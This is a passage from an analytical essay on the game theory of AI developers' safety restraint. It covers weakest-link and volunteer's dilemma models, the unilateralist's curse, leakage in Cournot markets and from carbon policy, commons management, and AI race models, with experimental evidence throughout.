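Suppose any developer could cause a catastrophe by releasing a certain kind of model, and each rival independently holds back with probability 0.9. One developer's restraint is decisive only if all of its rivals hold back as well:

probability of being decisive = 0.9^(n−1)

The probability that one developer's restraint is decisive is 0.81 with three developers and 0.39 with ten, close to the earlier figures for additive risk. As before, the result depends on how careful the rivals are. The probability is 0.91 with ten developers if each rival holds back with probability 0.99, but only 0.25 with three if each rival holds back with probability 0.5.

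In Varian's weakest-link model, safety depends only on the lowest effort, so any effort above that is wasted. Suppose each developer's payoff is 10 ln m minus its own effort, where m is the lowest effort in the industry. Each developer is willing to match the others' effort up to 10, which is also the level they would choose jointly. A developer that cuts back lowers its own safety along with everyone else's, so it gains nothing by free riding. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical developers.

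This result no longer holds when developers differ. If safety effort costs one of three developers 2 per unit, that developer stops at 5 units. The others stop there too, because extra effort would gain them nothing, even though the joint optimum is 7.5. Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost of effort. If each developer has an independent one in ten chance of having such a high cost, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten.

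*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies a similar idea to frontier AI. It warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry and predicts "significantly lower than efficient levels of care". This prediction differs from Varian's result for identical developers because the danger is different. If each company can have an accident of its own, even the most careful company lowers everyone's risk by taking more care. Because it has no reason to count the others' gain, free riding returns.

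The choice of model also matters for liability. In Varian's strict version, safety needs care from both firms, so making one firm pay for all the harm that a failure does to the other isn't enough. The second firm would be fully compensated and would stop taking care. Varian's solution is to set a standard of due care and hold any firm that falls below it liable, which is close to a common rule.

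### Caution in groups of different sizes

Even if everyone would gain from a high minimum, a group may not reach one. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked groups of 14 to 16 students to each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level in the group, minus 10 cents times their own level. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

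In the first round, about a third of the 107 players chose 7 and only two chose 1. By the fourth round, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth, 72 percent of players chose 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 settling on 7.

The payoffs help explain the difference. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all of them choose 7. That requires being more than 50 percent sure of the other player in a pair, but about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14 in a group of 15. In a large group, a little doubt about each of the others is enough to make players give up on 7, even if they aren't selfish.

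Groups of four, which are closer in size to the group of frontier AI developers, seem to cooperate fairly well. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) ran a game in which the group received a benefit only if all four members contributed, and contributing cost each member 40 percent of what they stood to gain. Between 74 and 93 percent of players contributed. Other experimenters got large groups to cooperate by starting with a small group and adding a few players at a time, but this worked only if the newcomers could see how the group had behaved before they joined.

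Seeing what others have done also helps in another way. Varian shows that if weakest-link players move in turn, they reach the best of the possible equilibria, because the first mover knows that the next will match its effort. When total effort matters, however, the first mover may do nothing and leave the work to the next. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players move in sequence and found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as the theory predicts. A developer is therefore more likely to maintain its restraint in a weakest-link problem if its rivals can verify it.

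### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can release a dangerous model without being reckless or greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone, and who each want to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Each agent estimates the action's net benefit, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive, even if all the others expect it to do harm.

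If the true value of the action is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors cite Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this before, but Austin was the one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

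The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that all the other bidders think the winner paid too much, so the winner may have done so. Similarly, a developer about to release a kind of model that several capable rivals have withheld should ask what they know that it doesn't.

The model assumes that errors are independent and that the action has the same value whoever takes it. Frontier developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. Many of them would also dispute the second assumption, because they believe a release is safer in their own hands than in a rival's. They also have commercial reasons to release, which makes an unwise release more likely than the model predicts.

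Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If that is impractical, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, because its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting. In their example, where the true value is equally likely to be good or bad, an agent with one counterpart should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and an agent with three only if it is above 1. Agents can also leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

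The higher threshold makes sense for an agent that cares only about the common good. It can ignore the cases where a rival goes ahead anyway, because its restraint then changes nothing it cares about. A company can't ignore them, because it loses customers whether or not its restraint makes a difference. More developers therefore give a company better reason to doubt its own optimism, but also make it more likely to lose customers through restraint that achieves nothing.

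The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A safety rule that needed every developer's signature would have the same weakness, because the developer with the lowest opinion of the rule would decide whether it was adopted.

One objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought a leak would do no good. They concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The forum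 post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is based on their concession. The historical record is also a weak guide to releases that nobody can reverse, such as Austin's rabbits or an open-weight model, because others cannot reject these as they could a bold idea.

### When one careful developer is enough

When a single contribution is enough, having more developers may not help. Suppose a public test for dangerous behaviour would be worth 10 units to every developer and would cost 2 units to produce. A lone developer would produce it, but one with rivals might wait for another to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

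Let b be the benefit to each developer, c the cost of volunteering and p the probability that each developer volunteers. A developer that volunteers gets b − c for certain. One that doesn't gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 volunteers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). In equilibrium, a developer that chooses at random must do equally well either way:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

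This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, so

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the probability that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). For the test, c/b is 0.2.

| Number of developers | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The last column rises because each developer is more likely to hold back when there are more developers. The chance that all of a developer's rivals hold back has to stay at 20 percent, or the developer would no longer be indifferent between volunteering and holding back. The chance that nobody volunteers is that 20 percent multiplied by the chance that this developer also holds back. In other equilibria, one particular developer always volunteers and the rest never do, but these require the developers to know which of them should volunteer.

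Experiments support only part of this prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, used groups of 2 to 12 people. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the theory. Axel Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, assigned each of 203 participants between 1 and 100 co-players. They volunteered more often than the theory predicts, and the rate did not fall steadily with group size.

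Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, found the same with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia who played only once. Everyone in a group earned 10 euros if at least one member volunteered. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31 percent volunteered in groups of 3, 20 percent in groups of 15, 23 percent in a group of 39 and 21 percent in a group of 103. The theory predicts a fall from 29 percent in groups of 3 to less than 1 percent in a group of 103. Among the three-person groups, 67 percent had a volunteer when volunteering cost 5 euros and 41 percent when it cost 8 euros. But all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whatever the cost.

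Goeree and colleagues attribute the result to noise. If people sometimes choose the option that pays slightly less, a large group will usually contain someone who volunteers. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) suggest in *Let Me, or Let George?* that some people want to be the one who helps. They gave a $10 bonus to every member of a group except one, and asked whether anyone would give up part of it for the member who got nothing. Between 15 and 36 percent of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the donor received public credit. If developers were eager to help at the same rates, a group of ten would have an 80 to 99 percent chance of including at least one eager developer, compared with 28 to 59 percent for a pair.

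Companies deciding whether to fund safety research aren't much like students deciding whether to give up a few euros, but these results make it doubtful that a larger field would be worse at producing a safety method that everyone can use. A larger field may instead produce the same method several times. In the group of 103, about 22 people volunteered when one would have been enough. Ten laboratories that each developed the same test in secret would waste effort in the same way.

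### When enough developers are needed

If a good needs at least k contributors out of n, a developer's contribution is decisive only if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. If each contributes with probability p, Bolle and Spiller give the chance of this as

C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 developers from the other n − 1. The volunteer's dilemma is the case where k = 1, and the weakest link is the case where k = n. The table shows how often one developer's contribution is decisive.

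| Contributors needed | Chance that each rival contributes | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| One | 90% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| A majority | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A majority | 90% | 18% | 0.7% |
| All | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| All | 90% | 81% | 39% |

In every row, the chance that one developer's restraint is decisive falls as the number of developers grows, but by very different amounts. A cautious developer with nine mostly cautious rivals is still quite likely to be decisive if safety requires restraint from everyone, but is almost never decisive if a majority is enough. In the majority case, safety is nearly certain without that developer's restraint, so it adds little value.

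These odds also affect whether a self-interested developer will contribute. If it doesn't know what the others will do, contributing is worthwhile only if its chance of being decisive exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. When a majority is needed, that chance is at most 50 percent with three developers and about 26 percent with ten. If joining the incident-reporting scheme costs each developer 40 percent of what it would gain, three developers might support it without coordinating, but ten would not. Six of the ten could solve the problem by agreeing to join together, since each of them would then be certain to be decisive.

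People do seem to respond to being decisive. In Bolle and Spiller's experiments, players whose contribution would have made the difference in one round were more likely to contribute in the next, even with new partners. The eager volunteers Bergstrom and colleagues identified help much less here. If 15 to 36 percent of developers are eager to contribute, the chance that at least six out of ten are eager is between 0.1 and 11 percent.

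### When one release teaches the others

Besides guessing what the others will do, a developer may have to guess whether its own model is safe, and a rival's release can help it find out. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately for one period first. A release reveals whether that system is safe and, because the two systems are similar, gives the rival evidence about its own. If the released system is unsafe, its owner pays for some of the harm and withdraws it. If it is safe, its owner keeps more than half of the market when the rival enters later.

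Suppose a firm with the market to itself earns 1 unit per period from a safe system and loses 1 unit from an unsafe one, and the chance that a system is unsafe is 55 percent. Suppose also that the systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and that private testing catches every flaw. The model then gives these expected profits for a firm.

| First mover's later market share | Both release now | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both wait |
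|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.225 |
| 70% | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.225 |
| 80% | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.225 |

The two firms always do best together if both wait. When the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, each prefers to wait whatever its rival does. At 80 percent, each prefers to release whatever its rival does, so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited. At 70 percent, each wants to do the same as the other, so they may both wait or both rush. Choi and colleagues call this kind of rush a race driven by fear of missing out. One firm's restraint is most useful at 70 percent, because a credible promise to wait would be enough to make the other wait too.

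Competition can also delay release. Suppose testing catches only 80 percent of unsafe systems, the chance that a system is unsafe is 60 percent, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm that releases alone then expects to earn 0.04, while a rival that waits to see what happens expects 0.16. If both wait, each expects 0.092. Neither wants to go first, even though their combined expected earnings would be 0.200 if one did and 0.184 if both waited. This resembles a volunteer's dilemma in which the volunteer is the firm that releases first and so provides information about safety.

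The firms wait too long only when judged by their joint profit. If a catastrophe would do great harm to society and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society is best off when neither firm releases early. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which is not true of an open-weight model or of a catastrophe that happens only once.

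The model has only two firms, so we can only infer what it implies for a larger field. With ten firms, nine could learn from a single release, which probably makes each firm more tempted to wait for another to go first. But each firm would also have nine rivals that might release before it, and so more reason to fear missing out. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the market the first firm to release can keep, and on how much a rival's release reveals that private testing would not.

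## When rivals take up what one developer gives up

When one developer holds back, its rivals may gain chips and staff as well as customers. Leakage is the part of its cutback that rivals undo by expanding or speeding up. The leakage rate is r/a, where r is the rise in rivals' hazards and a is the cut in the developer's own. At 80 percent, a fifth of the reduction remains, and above 100 percent, restraint raises the total risk.

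Economists first met this problem in fishing. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argued that fishermen overexploit the sea because it yields no economic rent, meaning profit beyond what it takes to keep boats in business. Suppose each boat on a fishing ground catches fish worth 100 − B a day, where B is the number of boats, and costs 40 a day to run. New boats arrive as long as they can make a profit, so the number settles at 60, where each boat just covers its costs. A single owner of the ground would send out 30 boats and make a profit of 900 a day.

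If one of the 60 skippers stays home to protect the fish, the other 59 boats each catch fish worth 41, and the extra profit attracts another boat, so leakage is 100 percent. In his better-known essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Garrett Hardin blamed such problems on free will in a world of limited capacity. Karpoff (2021) considers this a mistake because Gordon and others had already traced these problems to open access, where nobody can keep anyone else out.

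Frontier AI is much harder to enter than a fishing ground. The number of developers is more or less fixed for at least a few months, which is the situation standard oligopoly theory describes.

### Leakage with a fixed number of firms

In the model of the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Let Q be total output and A − Q the profit on each unit, where A is a constant. A firm that sells q units then earns q × (A − Q). One more unit brings in A − Q but takes 1 off the profit on each of the q units the firm already sells, so the firm expands until

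q = A − Q

Now suppose that one of the n firms commits to producing x, whatever the others do. The other n − 1 firms still each produce A − Q, so total output is

Q = x + (n − 1)(A − Q)

Solving for Q gives

Q = [x + (n − 1)A] / n

Since x is divided by n, the other firms together add (n − 1)/n of a unit when the committed firm produces one unit less, so total output falls by only 1/n of a unit. For example, if A is 120, three firms each produce 30. If one of them cuts its output to 18, the other two each raise theirs to 34, and the total falls by 4 instead of 12.

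| Number of firms | Leakage | Fall in total output per unit given up | Profit the firm loses per unit of total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 40 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.33 | 60 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.20 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.10 | 98 |

The last column is for a small cut when A is 120. A firm with many rivals earns less on each unit, so it loses less on each unit it gives up, but it must give up more units to lower the total by one. It gives up two units at a loss of about 20 each when there are two firms, and ten units at a loss of almost 10 each when there are ten.

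A common rule that made every firm produce one unit less would cause no leakage, because no firm could expand. Total output would fall by n units. With two firms, that is 4 times the reduction one firm would achieve by cutting a unit alone, and with ten firms it is 100 times.

### What raises or lowers the rate

These percentages assume that the firms sell identical products and can expand at a constant cost per unit. If each additional unit costs more to make than the last, rivals take up less. When the cost of an additional unit rises as fast as the price falls, leakage is 33 percent with two firms and 82 percent with ten. Leakage is also lower if customers see the products as different. If a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price half as much as the firm's own extra unit does, leakage is 25 percent with two firms and 75 percent with ten.

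Capacity matters even more, because a rival whose chips are all busy can't take on new customers, so leakage is zero until it gets more chips. But a limited supply of chips can also make leakage worse. If a careful developer cancels an order for scarce chips, its rivals will probably buy them, and the leakage of computing power will be close to 100 percent. If it instead uses the chips for safety tests, none of that computing power leaks. A developer that wants its restraint to lower total risk therefore has a reason to keep its chips.

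Over a longer period, new firms can enter. In Cournot's model with a fixed cost of entry, they keep entering until profits return to their earlier level, and leakage reaches 100 percent, as it does in the fishery.

Leakage of hazard, which is what matters to society, equals the formula's leakage of output multiplied by how dangerous a unit of rivals' output is compared with a unit of the careful developer's. Cutting output therefore raises total risk if rivals are more than n/(n − 1) times as dangerous per unit. That threshold is 2 with two firms, 1.5 with three, and 1.11 with ten. In a crowded field, a developer that is slightly safer than the rest can therefore raise total risk by producing less, while the most careless developer reduces it most by cutting back.

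### Why two firms hold back and four do not

Cournot's theory also assumes that each firm pursues its own profit and doesn't coordinate with the others. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, tested this in laboratory markets with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, producing less than the theory predicts. Groups of three produced about the predicted amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the predicted amount or more.

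Collusion harms the customers of an ordinary product, but for the firm it is the same act as restraint, because each firm gives up profitable sales and relies on the others not to take them.

The example above suggests why the number of firms matters. With A at 120, joint profit is highest when the firms produce 60 units in total. If two firms split this output equally, each earns 1,800, and one that produces more than its share can earn 2,025, or 12.5 percent more. If four firms split it, each earns 900, and one that produces more than its share can earn 1,406, or 56 percent more. The other three can retaliate only by increasing their own output, which also hurts the firms that kept to their shares.

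More time doesn't seem to lead four firms to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran laboratory markets for 1,200 periods, and the two-firm markets slowly moved towards collusion. None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output always stayed above Cournot's prediction. The survey of earlier experiments in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mostly supports this pattern. In one experiment, firms that couldn't communicate held back more as their number fell from six to four and then to two. The difference between two firms and three is less certain, since in another experiment it was not significant when the players were managers.

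If only Anthropic and OpenAI count as rivals, leakage might be below the 50 percent that theory predicts. With four or more developers, these experiments give no reason to expect less leakage than the theory predicts, at least among firms that don't talk to each other.

### Carbon leakage

A country that taxes carbon when others don't is in a similar position to a developer that holds back alone, and researchers have measured leakage from climate policy many times. Foreign factories can take over the country's exports, and its lower demand for fuel makes fuel cheaper for everyone else. In *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, Misch and Wingender (2021) studied changes in energy prices in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. They estimated that when a country cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, emissions abroad rose by an average of 25 tonnes. The estimated leakage rate was 7 percent for the United States,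 14 percent for China and 42 percent for Norway.

Small countries may therefore leak more, although this result comes partly from Misch and Wingender's method. They assumed that every country is equally sensitive to energy prices, so their estimates differ only because some countries trade more carbon relative to their emissions. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020) got a similar result with a different method. In *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, they modelled a national carbon tax in Denmark and found leakage of about 70 percent.

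Carbon leakage falls when more emitters act together. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modelling studies whose estimates ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. The estimated rate was almost 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percent of world emissions that a scheme covered. Leakage also depends on which emitters join. One study they discuss, which looked only at lost competitiveness, estimated leakage at 28 percent if the European Union acted alone but 3 percent if China joined it.

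Sometimes rivals take up everything that one party gives up. In an example from *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021), a Dutch carbon price cuts the emissions of Dutch power stations by one tonne. The Netherlands then imports more electricity, and power stations elsewhere in Europe emit one tonne more.

Leakage can exceed 100 percent. Daubanes, Henriet and Schubert (2021), in *Unilateral CO2 Reduction Policy with More Than One Carbon Energy Source*, modelled a country that replaces coal with gas, which is cleaner. Other countries can burn the coal it gives up, while its demand for gas leads producers to extract more of it. Daubanes and colleagues found that such a policy in the United States could raise world emissions under plausible assumptions, but that the result depended heavily on how readily coal and gas producers change their output.

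Studies of carbon prices after governments introduced them have generally found less leakage than models predicted. Chen and colleagues pooled the better studies and found no significant effect on international trade. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that two decades of climate laws had increased leakage, and suggested that the long-run rate in rich countries might be negative. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits during most of the years studied, so many firms never faced the full cost.

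However, Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that companies subject to carbon trading in Europe and China moved investment to places without it. If AI is similar, rivals might take up little of what a developer gives up during a six-week delay, because they don't have time to build new capacity, but they would take up much more if the restraint were permanent.

The average of about 25 percent is well below the 50 to 90 percent in Cournot's model. One likely reason is that steel and cement are expensive to ship. Another is that countries cut emissions partly by using cleaner energy, which leaves foreign competitors no lost production to take over. AI services cross borders at almost no cost, so rivals probably replace a larger share of what a developer gives up by withholding a model than foreign producers do under a carbon tax.

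A safety method that rivals can copy may reduce their risky work instead of increasing it. The OECD's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* found that, in manufacturing, carbon taxes and emissions trading increased the emissions embodied in imports, while support for clean technology tended to reduce them.

### What AI developers share

AI developers compete for customers somewhat as fishing boats compete for a stock of fish, since a company that signs a contract with one developer will usually buy less from the others. But when a developer withholds a model, some customers would rather wait six weeks than switch to a rival, and others would do without. If the developer withholds the model because it is good at hacking, the people who try hardest to find a substitute may be the ones who planned to misuse it. Rivals could then take up a larger share of the hazard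 than of the revenue.

Rivals can usually use the chips that one developer gives up, since two developers can't use the same chip at the same time. Researchers are also scarce. A developer that pauses may lose people who want to build the most capable models, and they take their knowledge to a rival, but it may also attract people who want to work somewhere careful.

Public tolerance of accidents is different because leakage is probably low. Suppose governments would halt the whole industry after a third serious accident. A developer that avoids an accident leaves more tolerance for its rivals, but they will use it up only if they had been careful for fear of a halt. The main gain therefore goes to the industry as a whole, which stays free to operate.

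Public tolerance also resembles the pastures and forests that villages manage together. Ostrom (1990) compared mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan, irrigation in the Philippines and fisheries in Turkey and Canada, among other cases. Some of these communities had kept their shared resource in good condition, which Gordon's model of an open-access fishery would not predict. They had set their own rules, made their promises credible and monitored one another, while other communities had tried to do this and failed.

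Field researchers disagree about how group size affects this. In China's Wolong Nature Reserve, the authorities assigned forest parcels to groups of 1 to 16 households and paid them to guard against illegal logging. Households couldn't choose their group, so the cooperative ones couldn't gather in groups of a certain size. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (2013), Yang, Liu and colleagues found that monitoring per household peaked at about nine days a year, in groups of eight or nine. Forest cover also increased most in groups of nine, by 15.8 percent between 2001 and 2007.

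Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. Each additional household made any one household 15 percent more likely to do no monitoring. But larger groups were also more likely to punish members who shirked, and strong enforcement cut shirking by 52 percent. In 2001, the political scientist Arun Agrawal and the economist Sanjeev Goyal offered a related explanation for why medium-sized groups were the most likely to pay for guards in the village forests of the Indian Himalayas. They argued that a guard costs too much per household in a small village, and that large villages have more trouble getting their members to follow the rules.

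Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom later warned that group size may result from good institutions as well as cause them, since a well-run group can admit more members. That objection is weaker for Wolong, where the authorities chose the groups.

Ten frontier developers would be close to the best group size in Wolong, but only by coincidence. The reserve's authorities paid the households, checked their parcels and docked the whole group's pay if they found illegal logging that nobody had reported. No authority has such power over all AI developers. Group size could still affect them in the same two ways. With more firms, each is more tempted to leave inspections to the others, but more firms can share the cost of inspectors.

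### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Developers often defend a risky project by saying that a rival would do it anyway. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. At least one rival is able to build the system.
2. That rival will build it soon if we do not.
3. The rival's system will be at least as dangerous as ours.
4. The rival would not build it if we did.

If all four are true, refusing to build the system doesn't lower the risk.

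The rival's ability is usually the easiest premise to defend, because several developers are within about six months of the leaders. Its intentions are harder to establish. For example, DeepSeek's quick response to o1 shows how fast a rival can follow a release, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

People often overlook the last premise. If the rival will build its system whatever we do, building ours as well means two dangerous systems instead of one. In the earlier ten-developer example, one developer's withdrawal helped even though the other nine continued. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a much weaker excuse than "someone else will build it instead". The exception is when one source is enough to create the danger, as with an open-weight model, because a second source then adds little risk.

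The argument can also be self-fulfilling. When each developer builds only because it expects the others to, all of them might stop if they believed the rest would. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development can instead resemble the earlier example in which neither of two developers waits, whatever the other does. In that case, changing what developers expect of one another would not be enough to stop them.

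Even when a rival steps in, the effect on risk depends on how soon it does so and how careful it is. The table covers the first year after a developer stops running a system with a hazard of 0.10 a year.

| What happens after the developer stops | Rivals' added hazard | Change in total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 0 | −0.100 |
| An equally careful rival replaces it after three months | 0.075 | −0.025 |
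| An equally careful rival replaces it at once | 0.100 | 0 |
| A rival with 50 percent more hazard replaces it after three months | 0.113 | +0.013 |
| A rival with 50 percent more hazard replaces it at once | 0.150 | +0.050 |

If an equally risky rival immediately takes up everything a developer gives up, society's risk doesn't change. If the rival takes three months to do so, the risk is lower for those three months. But if the danger comes from launching the system rather than running it, the delay only postpones the danger unless someone uses the time to make the launch safer. For example, if safety research lowers the hazard of a launch by 2 percent a month, three months of research would reduce it from 0.100 to 0.094.

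Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is based on the case where a less careful rival replaces the developer that pauses. In the table, stopping lowers the risk over one year only if that rival arrives more than four months late. Over three years, the rival would have to arrive more than a year late, because the benefit of the delay comes once while the extra hazard keeps adding up.

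A developer rarely knows whether a rival will replace it if it stops, so it has to consider how likely that is. In Roger Dearnaley's illustration, the hazard is 0.22 if Anthropic moves quickly and 0.51 if someone else does. If the hazard were zero when nobody replaced Anthropic, stopping would lower the expected hazard as long as the chance of replacement was below about 44 percent. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of being ready to step in, and only one of them does so. Stopping would then lower the expected hazard with five rivals, where the chance of replacement is 41 percent, but raise it with six, where the chance is 47 percent.

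## How more rivals raise the cost of caution in a race

A developer that waits may lose more than customers, chips and staff to its rivals. If the first company to reach some level of capability wins a large prize, such as market dominance, even a short delay could let a rival win it instead. How long a developer can wait without losing the prize depends on its lead, and leads tend to shrink as the number of developers grows.

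Suppose each of n developers has a capability drawn at random from the range 0 to 1. Their scores divide the range into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the piece between the two highest scores is the leader's lead. So

expected lead = 1/(n + 1)

If the whole range represents a year of progress, the leader is ahead by an average of four months with two developers, three months with three, and about five weeks with ten. With n developers, the chance that the lead is longer than a fraction d of the range is (1 − d)^n. A leader that waits six weeks therefore stays ahead 78 percent of the time with two developers, 69 percent with three, and 29 percent with ten.

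This assumes newcomers are as likely as existing developers to be near the front. A newcomer that starts far behind doesn't change the lead, so the number of developers within a few months of the leader matters more here than the total.

### Skimping on safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of such a race that later work often starts from. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is

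score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's enmity towards the other teams. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than the speed a team can gain by neglecting safety.

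Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for three assumptions about what the teams know. Suppose first that they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain ε × se/μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so it expects to lose ε/n. The two are equal when

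s = μ/(en)

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. The number of teams affects only the loss. A team with nine equal rivals will probably not win, so its own carelessness will probably not be what causes a disaster, and it gives up little by being careless.

If each team knows only its own capability, it is mostly the weak teams that skimp on safety. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

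If every team's capability is public, safety depends on the size of the leader's lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at the maximum if its lead is larger than e. With more teams, the average lead is smaller, so the winner is less careful.

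The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas for two settings. In the milder one, enmity is lower and skill matters more.

| Setting | Teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce (e = 1, μ = 2) | Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Fierce | Own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| Fierce | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
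| Milder (e = 0.5, μ = 4) | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Milder | Own capability | 5% | 3% | 4% | 34% |
| Milder | Everyone's capability | 12% | 17% | 27% | 44% |

Extra teams almost always increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. In the table, adding a third team lowers the risk from 5 to 3 percent. But each team also becomes less careful as the field grows, and this effect is much larger with ten teams.

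The same formulas show that one careful team reduces the risk of disaster less as the field grows. In the fierce setting, suppose that teams know nothing about capabilities and one of them insists on full safety while the others don't change their behavior. With three teams, the careful one wins 19 percent of the time, and the risk falls from 33 to 27 percent. With five teams, the risk falls from 60 to 58 percent. With ten, the careful team wins fewer than one race in a thousand, and the risk hardly changes.

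This result is so bleak partly because only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, which means a careful loser protects nobody. If losing developers also run dangerous systems, a loser that takes more care still removes its own hazard, as in the earlier examples with additive risk.

The model also makes the team with the highest score the winner, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a study of states competing over a dangerous military technology, instead treats a small lead as improving the odds of winning without guaranteeing victory. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Public information can then reduce or increase the danger, because rivals may relax if they learn that they are far apart, or compete harder if they learn that they are close. By this reasoning, public knowledge of the close benchmark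 scores of late 2026 would make the race more dangerous.

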